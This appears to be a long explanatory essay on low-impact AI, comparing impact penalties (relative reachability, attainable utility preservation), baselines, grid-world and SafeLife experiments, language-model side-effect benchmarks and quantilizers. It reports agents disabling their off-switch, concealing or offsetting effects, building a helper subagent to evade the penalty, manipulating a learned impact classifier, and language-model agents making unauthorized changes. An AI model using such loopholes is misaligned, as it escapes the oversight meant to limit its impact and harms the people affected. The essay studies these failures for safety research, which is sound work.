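An obvious fix is not to count effects that follow from completing the task. This lets the owner enjoy the pink car, but if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, it also exempts everything they do afterwards. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the causal structure of the agent's world model to separate effects of achieving the goal from effects that arise on the way. They acknowledge that this distinction doesn't perfectly match what people intend. If a badly built house later collapses, the collapse is an effect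 of achieving the goal and would be exempt, while spending money on materials is acceptable but arises on the way, so it would count. Another proposal, discussed on Arbital, is to allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. The objection given there is that anyone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to release less radioactivity than is typical.

Armstrong and Levinstein have a more promising method for when designers can name the benefit in advance. Suppose that an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and that a random pick goes out instead if the AI is off. A year later, the designers announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The AI measures its impact only across worlds in which they announce success, so it compares a world in which it gave good advice with one in which a random pick got lucky, a one-in-1,000 chance. Getting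 rich no longer counts as impact, but anything the AI does beyond what a lucky pick would have produced still does. A simpler version exempts the contents of the AI's message from the impact measure, which leaves the AI free to send a dangerous message.

Concealment and offsetting depend partly on this same flaw. An agent gains by hiding a pink car only if the measure both counts people's normal reaction to the car as impact and omits what the agent did to prevent that reaction. Mild search makes the agent less likely to choose the rare plan that exploits both errors. But the measure still penalizes normal reactions, so it still favors plans that please nobody.

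### When every act counts as enormous

A penalty can guide an agent only if it differs between plans. Suppose the measure counts how many things an action affects at all. Moving a thumb exerts a minute gravitational pull on distant atoms, so every action affects everything within its reach and has the highest possible measured impact. If each of the four plans in the car example had a measured impact of a million, a weight of 0.01 would lower all four scores by 10,000 and leave their order unchanged. The agent would do nothing, since only the null policy has zero measured impact. If the designers lowered the weight enough for the agent to act, to about one in a million, the agent would convert all reachable matter.

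Weather can have the same effect on a measure of the size of changes. Whatever the agent does, small disturbances to the atmosphere grow until almost every air molecule is somewhere else. Arbital asks why an agent that is already changing the weather as much as possible should hesitate to cause a hurricane on purpose.

Armstrong's answer is to measure changes in what the agent can predict. He and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have foreseen this, so the predicted chance of an Alice victory was the same for either breakfast. *The mathematics of reduced impact* adds that the agent must estimate the two probabilities separately before taking the difference. If the agent estimated the size of the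 difference directly, it would conclude that its action was bound to move some hurricane, and would count this as a large impact without knowing where the hurricane would be.

The commenters argued at length about whether this works. A critic imagined an AI that foresees that its answer will make the user sneeze and that the sneeze will prevent a hurricane, so it breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can. A defender offered a simplified model in which such foresight is extremely unlikely. In the model, a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events take place. If even one event besides the sneeze is an unpredictable coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is one half whether or not the agent makes someone sneeze.

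Another commenter, wedrifid, gave an example that didn't involve the weather. An AI answers a yes-or-no question about whether a computer program ever stops. Its answer amounts to a mathematical proof, which leads by foreseeable steps to new physics and a new source of energy. The AI can predict these consequences, so they count as impact, and it has a reason to interfere with them. Refusing to answer might also have large consequences. The defender replied that the designers could limit the measure to the world outside the box during the next hour, destroy the AI within that time, and read its answer afterwards. The critic then asked whether the impact measure still added anything, since the time limit and the destruction seemed to provide all the safety.

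If the penalty counts only predicted changes, an agent isn't penalized for altering weather that no one can forecast, but a capable agent is still penalized for the consequences it can foresee. Armstrong accepted that an AI able to trace such effects would do nothing under his rule. To keep it useful, he wanted variables that small actions affect only unpredictably and large actions affect predictably, and he admitted that these would be hard to find. Arbital also raises the concern that a measure of foreseeable harm would permit an AI to release poisons as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. A variable for the total number of people harmed would cover that case, but the designers would have to think of including it.

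A more capable agent can run into this flaw without searching any harder. During training, its model of the world may contain only a few causal links, so most of its actions seem to leave most things untouched. When it later learns that everything affects everything, the penalty stops distinguishing between plans and no longer keeps the agent's impact low. Arbital warns that this may happen only once the AI is too intelligent to shut down. Mild optimization would not prevent this, because it limits how hard the agent searches, and the failure comes from what the agent has learned.

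Counting only predictable changes still leaves open which changes matter. Naiff and Goel retell a case of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that any useful measure must draw on what people value, which weakens the original hope that "big impact" would be a much simpler idea than "bad impact". Later proposals such as relative reachability and attainable utility avoid long lists of physical variables by measuring changes in what an agent can reach or achieve.

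### An explicit measure or a prediction of human judgment

If a measure of impact has to draw on human values, Christiano's preference for learning from human judgments looks more attractive. A critic makes a similar case in the comments under Arbital's article on low impact. The agent would avoid any change that it predicted a human would call problematic if asked. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many changes and could treat them with caution.

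The critic mainly argued that a learner loses nothing by skipping the explicit measure. Suppose the learner can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and that 1 percent of big changes are important. It can then assign each big change a 1 percent chance of being important, and any better method it discovers is a gain. The critic added that learning had a better record than writing definitions by hand, that it would fit existing systems more easily, and that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition.

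The reply seems to be by Yudkowsky, since it mentions editing the article and Arbital lists him as the page's creator. He worried about how many warnings people can check. Ten checkers who each make four detailed and 40 quick checks a day can cover 440 items. If the AI ranks the catastrophic change as the thousandth most worrying, nobody will check it. The critic's example shows how this could happen. If a learner gave a thousand big changes the same 1 percent chance, the checkers would have no way to choose among them.

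Yudkowsky gave two further reasons for studying low impact explicitly. He expected the first powerful AI systems to be limited ones built from known algorithms, and designers could not assume that such systems would learn everything necessary. He also thought that if low impact has an understandable core, knowing it would give designers more confidence about what a trained system had learned. Without that knowledge, they might not notice that the system had learned a peculiar version of the concept, one that would fail in an odd case as soon as the system had new options, much as certain patterns of static can fool an image classifier.

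The two approaches handle different flaws well. A person asked about a pink car would say that the neighbors are free to stare at it, and a good predictor of human judgment would learn to predict that answer. This avoids penalizing intended benefits, a problem that no amount of mildness removes and that has been hard to solve with explicit measures. The predictor may be weaker against rare plans found by a hard search, because its errors are harder to locate in advance than those of a formula. The critic identified this as the main danger, which arises in the shift from weak agents with simple plans to smarter agents whose plans are partly optimized to look low-impact.

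Naiff and Goel lean toward learning the impact measure, and suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact after the agent has acquired its model of the world. They argue that people should agree more about impact than about value, since Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Designers could also be cautious and count a change as large if anyone would consider it large. But they warn that an agent might learn to manipulate the classifier and exploit its mistakes, so a learned measure needs protection from hard search as much as an explicit one does.

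Even a measure that could not choose plans on its own might help people choose. Arbital suggests using it to sort a plan's effects by size and show the operators every large one. They would then decide, for example, whether a growing population is an acceptable result of curing cancer. The measure would have to list every large effect, but it would not have to separate good effects from bad. It would therefore fail on the plan to hide the pink car, which would appear near the bottom of the list because its measured impact is 0.1.

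## Impact penalties tested in simulated worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein thought an impact measure might need billions of variables. In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers built measures that don't need a list of variables, and tested them in simulated worlds small enough that they could see exactly what the agent did. Both compare what the agent can still do after an action with what it could have done if it hadn't taken that action.

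The tests used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and changes its behavior to collect more numerical reward. Each agent was in effect a weak maximizer with an impact penalty, and only its small world and short training limited its search.

### States that become harder to reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to explain what an impact penalty should do. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The penalty for breaking the vase should outweigh the moment the robot saves by walking through it, while the penalty for breaking the eggs should be smaller than the value of the omelette. The paper's measure, relative reachability, is based on how many states of the world an action makes unreachable for the agent.

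Let N be the number of steps that the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. The reachability of y from x is then:

R(x; y) = γᴺ, or 0 if the agent can never get there

The discount factor γ is at most 1. At exactly 1, every state that the agent can eventually reach counts fully, and at lower values distant states count for less. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with a baseline state:

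impact = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In one test grid, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets the agent return to its exact starting state. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, therefore gives both routes the maximum impact of 1.

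As an invented example, suppose the world has ten states and γ is 1. Pushing the box to the right makes one state unreachable, and pushing it into the corner makes six unreachable, so relative reachability is 0.1 for the first route and 0.6 for the second. Suppose also that the first route takes two more moves, the agent loses one point per move, and the penalty applies once. The agent will then choose the first route if the penalty's weight is above 4, since at a weight of 4 the 0.5 difference in relative reachability exactly offsets the two points lost to extra moves.

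### The ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, discounted over time, that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in these numbers compared with doing nothing:

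score = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The box example can be worked through with two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If pushing the box to the right lowers both to 9, the total change is 2 and the penalty before weighting is 2/20 = 0.1. If pushing it into the corner lowers one goal to 0 and raises the other to 12, the total change is 12 and the penalty is 0.6. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the weighted penalty is about 0.40 for the corner and 0.07 for the push to the right. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and arriving two moves later reduces that by less than 0.01, so the agent takes the longer route and pushes the box to the right.

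The auxiliary goals can be random because actions that affect an agent's ability to pursue one goal tend to affect its ability to pursue others. Breaking a machine in a factory, for example, interferes with many things that anyone might want to do there. So if the designers later find that they specified the wrong task, an agent that can still pursue random goals can probably still pursue the right one.

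Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains, such as the rise from 10 to 12 in the example. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its ability to pursue almost any goal. If only losses counted, the agent could hide in the factory without being penalized.

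### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can bring the dish back, so the world moves away from its starting state even if the agent stands still. The agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

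With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating. But this baseline encourages offsetting. In a second grid, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as impact at every later step. If 18 steps remain and the agent leaves the vase alone, it is penalized 18 times. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks four steps later, it is penalized about four times and keeps the reward. Raising or lowering the penalty's weight does not change which course is penalized less.

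Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the agent has rescued a vase, later baselines include the intact vase, so the penalty for the rescue applies only once and the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes its fall too. The remedy is to project both futures, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare them later.

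The delay can hide almost all of an action's impact. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of 1, while a comparison with continued inaction, which ends in shutdown, gives a difference of 250.

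Even with this correction, the baseline works badly when inaction is dangerous, as in a self-driving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would crash if the agent did nothing, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but a default that works for every task is hard to define.

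### Results in the grids

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents for 10,000 episodes, tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best weight for each combination of measure and grid. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant the unsafe behavior.

In two of the three grids, an agent with a badly designed penalty scored much lower than an agent with none. In the sushi grid, the agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. Both relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0 with the starting-state baseline, but came close to 1 with the inaction or stepwise baseline. In the vase grid, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline scored 0. Every measure did well in this grid with the stepwise baseline.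 In the box grid, the agent with no penalty scored 0, and both measures came close to 1 with every baseline.

The researchers chose each weight using the true performance score, which the agents never saw. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes. A score of 0 means that even the best of the eight weights didn't help. A success is weaker evidence, because a designer who doesn't know the side effect in advance can't pick the best weight this way.

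Turner and colleagues tested their agents in five grid worlds. The agents learned the value of 30 random auxiliary goals over 6,000 episodes, and most then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Grid | What the agent should avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP with a one-step comparison, a starting-state baseline, or a penalty for losses only |
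| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP with an inaction baseline |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. It used the stepwise baseline, looked nine steps ahead, and counted gains as well as losses. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that goals are connected. Relative reachability was tested in its original form, with an inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

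These grids show clearly which design choice causes which failure. They are weaker evidence that the full version is safe, because each grid tests for one flaw someone had already thought of. Krakovna and colleagues did not claim a complete solution, since there might be bad incentives they had not considered.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. Small disturbances can spread and produce complicated patterns. An agent moves through the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a blue area, or one point for each red cell it removes, and one more for reaching the exit. Green patterns do not affect the reward and are often fragile. In some levels, "spawners" keep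 producing random yellow growth.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Some agents also lost λ reward for each cell that differed from its starting state, and regained it if they restored the cell. To measure side effects, the researchers ran each level for 1,000 more steps after the episode ended, with and without the agent's earlier actions, and computed the earth mover's distance between the average patterns. They tested the agents on 100 fixed levels of each type, ten times per level.

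The results for the removal task, as fractions of the maximum possible value, were:

| Weight λ | Task done, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task done, with spawners | Green damage, with spawners | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

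Without spawners, a penalty weight of 1.0 reduced damage to the green patterns by about 30 percent, and the agent still did nearly as much of its task. With spawners, a weight of 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. An untouched yellow pattern scores about 0.1 because it grows differently each time, so the agent with no penalty had hardly disturbed the yellow patterns. The penalized agent destroyed new growth to bring the world closer to its starting state. Its average episode lengthened from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. At a weight of 1.5, the agent left the yellow patterns alone but did almost none of its task.

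This is the same incentive as in the sushi grid, but here the agent always has something new to suppress. Its effect varied by task. When agents had to create patterns near spawners, yellow damage stayed at about 0.1 up to a penalty weight of 1.0 and reached 0.27 at 1.5. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64 percent to 6.7 percent and did not reduce damage to the green patterns.

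### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife. The earlier grids had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, too many for an agent to learn to pursue goals that assign a random value to each one. The researchers instead gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, to maximize a number that a neural network computed from each view of the world. The network learned to compress views into that number from 100,000 steps of the agent moving at random. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize the number, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

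Compared with a PPO agent without a penalty, the AUP agent did as follows:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

An agent with the simple starting-state penalty did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. Near spawners it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of a perfect agent but not necessarily of one still learning. They suspected that the AUP penalty had also helped the agent learn its task faster.

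If so, part of the improvement did not come from the mechanism the theory describes. Another surprise was that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although in the 2019 grids more goals had led to fewer side effects. The agents were also tested on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew, but AUP agents still caused fewer than PPO agents. Finally, the 2020 experiments counted only damage to green cells, so they do not show whether AUP agents spared the yellow growth, where the earlier penalty had done the most harm.

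### A helper that holds the power

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can do. According to Naiff and Goel, Armstrong showed that an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent, called a subagent.

Suppose that an AUP agent has two auxiliary goals worth 10 each. If it took control of a city, each might rise to 1,000, for a total change of 1,980. Dividing by the goals' original total of 20 gives a penalty of 99 before weighting. The agent could instead build a helper that takes control of the city and works on the agent's task, but does not obey the agent and leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. Both goals would still be worth 10 to the agent, so its measured impact would be close to zero even though the city had been taken over.

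The helper has to be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, or its power would count as the agent's own. It must also have some limits, so that building it does not incur a large penalty, but Naiff and Goel describe these limits as loose. The loophole exists only for penalties on gains, because an agent penalized for losing abilities is still penalized if a helper takes them away.

AUP, which did best in the grids, passed the off-switch test because it counts gains, but a helper can evade that part of the penalty. Counting only losses would close this loophole, but it would also remove the limit on the agent's power and again give it a reason to disable its off-switch.

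The loophole also weakens an advantage that Arbital claims for low impact over mild optimization, which is that an agent with an impact penalty has a reason to pass the penalty on to anything it builds. The argument depends on the penalty covering changes in the world, whoever causes them. If it covers only changes in the agent's own abilities, the agent can build a helper without one. The grid tests could not have revealed this because their agents could only move and push things, not build a helper. As with the backup agent, a milder search would be less likely to find such a plan.

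### Relaxing the penalty step by step

Turner and colleagues (2019) suggest that designers start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing useful, then lower its weight until the agent just manages its task. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had rejected this kind of trial and error because a single step might skip the whole safe range.

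AUP's formula gives designers a starting point for choosing the penalty weight, λ, because it divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In the grids, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces all of those abilities to zero, so the unweighted penalty is exactly 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, no agent reached the goal, regardless of the grid or the random goals. The 2020 version of the formula left out the division by total ability. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving. The weight rose gradually from 0.001 during training because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early may learn only to do nothing.

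The method also depends on an accurate impact measure, because relaxing the penalty only guards against a weight that is too low. As λ falls, the first plan to appear is the one with the most task value per unit of measured impact, which in the car example is the plan to hide the car.

The other reasons for pessimism also concern the measure. Random auxiliary goals can replace knowledge of what people value only to the extent that human goals resemble random ones. Doing nothing is not always a safe default. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in any world much larger than a grid, and in a random world the agent may never see the same state twice. Krakovna and colleagues also mention the quantilizer, which can help prevent side effects but provides no way to measure them.

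### Tests with language models

The experiments described so far are six to eight years old and used small programs trained for one game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty for agents based on large language models, as part of a wider method for supervising capable systems with weaker ones. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between these models' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default.

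The method also adjusts the weight automatically. After each step, the weight changes by a fixed rate times the difference between the observed violation and a target. With a rate of 0.1 and a target of 10 percent, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so the agent settles at about one violation in ten steps.

Overman and Bayati tested their method in text adventure games that track ethical violations such as theft and deception. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent of steps, and average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. They also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid where the amount of wildlife changed with the seasons. On a sample summer run, their agent did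 61 units of harm, compared with 88 for the AUP agent. On a winter run, their agent did more harm than the AUP agent, 55 units against 19, but explored 36 squares while the AUP agent explored 19.

The tests show that a penalty of this form can steer a language-model agent. They provide less evidence about impact in the original sense, because the smaller models scored actions for harm, honesty and fairness, and the cautious default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The automatic adjustment also learns from violations after they occur, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, the main reason for wanting low-impact agents.

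*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language-model agents cause side effects when they have no impact penalty. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed in advance which changes the user had authorized for each task. A program then checked every change the agents made. The agents reached the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs. They made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

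In many of these cases, the agent was guessing. When asked to forward an email and two matched the description, agents often sent one without asking which the user meant. Even in tasks with clear instructions, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to the customer's email. The benchmark measures whether a change was authorized, not how much harm it did. It also requires someone to write a separate list of permitted changes for each task, which a general impact measure is meant to avoid.

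The same researchers tried a rule that made agents confirm before acting. The rule cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

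## The quantilizer, an agent that searches less hard

A quantilizer, unlike the penalized agents in the grid tests, leaves its score unchanged and limits how it picks a plan. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the MIRI agenda, proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing her results, describes a quantilizer based on human behavior as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

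### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution of ordinary plans. The base distribution might contain the plans that people would come up with, weighted by how likely a person is to carry them out. The agent then takes these steps:

1. It ranks the plans by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps plans until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q.
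3. It picks one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the car example, suppose that the score is only the chance that the car ends up pink, that q is 0.1, and that the base distribution is the column for ordinary behavior. The agent keeps the conversion of matter (0.0001), the concealment (0.001) and the careful job (0.0989), which add up to 0.1. Dividing each probability by 0.1 gives the chances of picking them, which are 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 98.9 percent. If q were 0.5, the agent would also count 0.4 of the ordinary job's 0.9 to fill the top half, and would pick that job 80 percent of the time.

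At q = 1, the agent draws from the whole base distribution and so imitates it. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer over the plans in that distribution. A quantilizer applies at most log₂(1/q) bits of optimization pressure, or about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1.

### A bound on costs that nobody specified

A quantilizer can make a plan more likely only up to a limit. Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. Then, for every plan:

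Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

A plan that the agent keeps in full reaches this limit, a plan at the cut-off may fall short of it, and the rest have no chance at all. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The expected cost is each plan's cost multiplied by its probability, added up over all plans, so:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as an agent that samples its actions directly from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much.

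The designers don't have to know what could go wrong, because the same bound covers harm to bystanders, damage that nobody has thought of yet, and mistakes in the score. MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple will probably be fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap. To choose q in their version, designers estimate the average error of the score under the base distribution and decide how much error they can accept. If the average error is 0.001 and they can accept 0.02, they should set q to 0.001/0.02 = 0.05.

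### The four plans at different settings

The bound can be checked against the table of plans:

| q | Car ends up pink | Honest paint job | Concealment | Conversion of matter | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 95.1% | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 100,004 |
| 0.1 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000,011 |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 89% | 10% | 1% | 10,000,101 |
| 0.001 | 97.3% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100,000,900 |
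| 0.0001 | 99.9999% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000,000,000 |

At q = 0.1, the expected harm is just under ten times the base distribution's 100,004. It nearly reaches the bound because almost all of the harm comes from the plan to convert matter, which the agent makes as likely as the rule allows.

Each reduction in q improves the rate of success a little and multiplies the harm by about ten. The chance of an honest paint job falls slowly at first, then reaches zero once q drops to 0.0011, because harmful plans then fill the whole quota. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilizing risky because it gives designers a knob that seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the agent fails, possibly all at once.

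The 0.1-quantilizer usually behaves better than the maximizer with an impact penalty, which hides the car every time. But the penalized maximizer does 1,000 units of harm, and the quantilizer does about a thousand times more on average because it converts all reachable matter once in a thousand jobs. The quantilizer is mild but not low-impact. Its score doesn't penalize that plan, and it chooses the plan rarely only because the plan is rare in ordinary behavior.

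Plans with vast effects may also be common. Suppose that shops sold self-copying painting robots, and 5 percent of people who wanted a pink car used them, with the same result as the conversion of matter. The 0.1-quantilizer would then choose the robots half the time. The guarantee would still hold, but it would not make the agent safe, because it allows up to ten times the expected harm of ordinary behavior, which would already be catastrophic.

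### Playing against an unknown cost

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is.

For the proof, suppose a strategy picks some plan a with probability greater than γ(a)/q. Let that plan cost 1/γ(a) and every other plan cost nothing, so that the expected cost under the base distribution is exactly 1. The strategy's expected cost is then more than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. A strategy that keeps the guarantee must therefore respect the limit for every plan. A quantilizer gets the most utility within those limits by giving the best plan as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

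The theorem can also be read as a game. The designers choose a strategy, and an opponent who knows their choice decides what the hidden cost will be. The opponent must keep the average cost of ordinary behavior at or below some amount k, but can otherwise put the cost anywhere. It will put all of it on the plan that the agent has made most common relative to the base distribution. A maximizer that always converts matter has raised that plan's frequency 10,000-fold, so the opponent can make it pay 10,000k. A 0.1-quantilizer never pays more than 10k. In general, the designers can count on:

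expected utility of the quantilizer − k/q

If k is known, designers can use this formula to choose q. In the car example, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee when k is between about 0.000014 and 0.001, on a scale where a pink car is worth 1. Below that range, searching harder gives a better guarantee, and above it, imitation does. Ordinary behavior in the table does 100,004 units of harm on average, so q = 0.1 has a better guarantee than imitation only if a unit of harm matters less than about a hundred-millionth as much as a pink car.

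*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, gives a reason to model the world as an opponent who knows the agent's strategy, even though the world is not trying to hurt anyone. The paper studies agents in worlds where some states report a false reward. Its quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those with a high observed reward. The agent's average loss is close to zero if few states are corrupt. Picking at random helps because the corrupt states tend to be exactly those that a reward-seeking agent prefers. They note that it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered by chance. The simple version of their result assumes that the agent can visit every state and then stay wherever it likes. Exploring this way is safe only if no state does lasting damage.

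### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

A satisficer accepts any plan that passes its threshold, including a plan to build a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer may avoid this problem, because "maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize." If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. Suppose one in a million ordinary plans for painting a car involves building a maximizer. A 0.1-quantilizer will choose such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however well the plan scores.

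Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers "tile", meaning that they build successors of the same kind. They see no special reason for a quantilizer to keep its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent, since a successor that searches harder will usually score higher.

These claims are compatible because they concern different situations. When the job is to paint a car, almost no ordinary plan includes writing a new agent, so the limit on rare plans makes the quantilizer unlikely to write one that abandons its method. When the job is to write the agent's next version, every plan in the base distribution produces a successor. If 1 percent of the designs human programmers would submit are maximizers, and these get the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose a maximizer 10 percent of the time. If each new version is another 0.1-quantilizer facing the same choice,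 the chance that a maximizer appears within ten generations is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The quantilizer thus has less reason than a satisficer to build a maximizer, but it isn't reflectively stable. Its protection depends on people's habits, as recorded in the base distribution, and may not last if people start building maximizers routinely.

### Finding a distribution to trust

The guarantee is relative to the agent's base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the average error under one.

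If the agent chooses among actions a human might take, as Taylor suggests, it is unclear how accurate the model of the human should be. A very accurate model might predict a person's next action with near certainty, which would leave the agent almost nothing to choose from. Any remaining variety would reflect the model's mistakes. One possible solution is to model the ideas that might have occurred to the person instead of the decision they made, since people often miss good plans because they didn't think of them.

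Language models offer a more practical source. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes training a model on human writing and asking it to continue a text in which a good person explains how they intend to do a task. Sampling many continuations and keeping one of the best gives a rough quantilizer. But the model may imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Harder selection may also favor continuations that imitate stranger authors, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

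The post's author concluded that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Finding a plan in the best millionth also takes about a million samples and yields only about 20 bits of optimization, and the author suspected that developers would get more from a larger model. A commenter replied that nobody had proposed quantilizers to make generative models safer, and that they are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training data really is safe and a little filtering is enough. The commenter was more worried that the data would not be safe.

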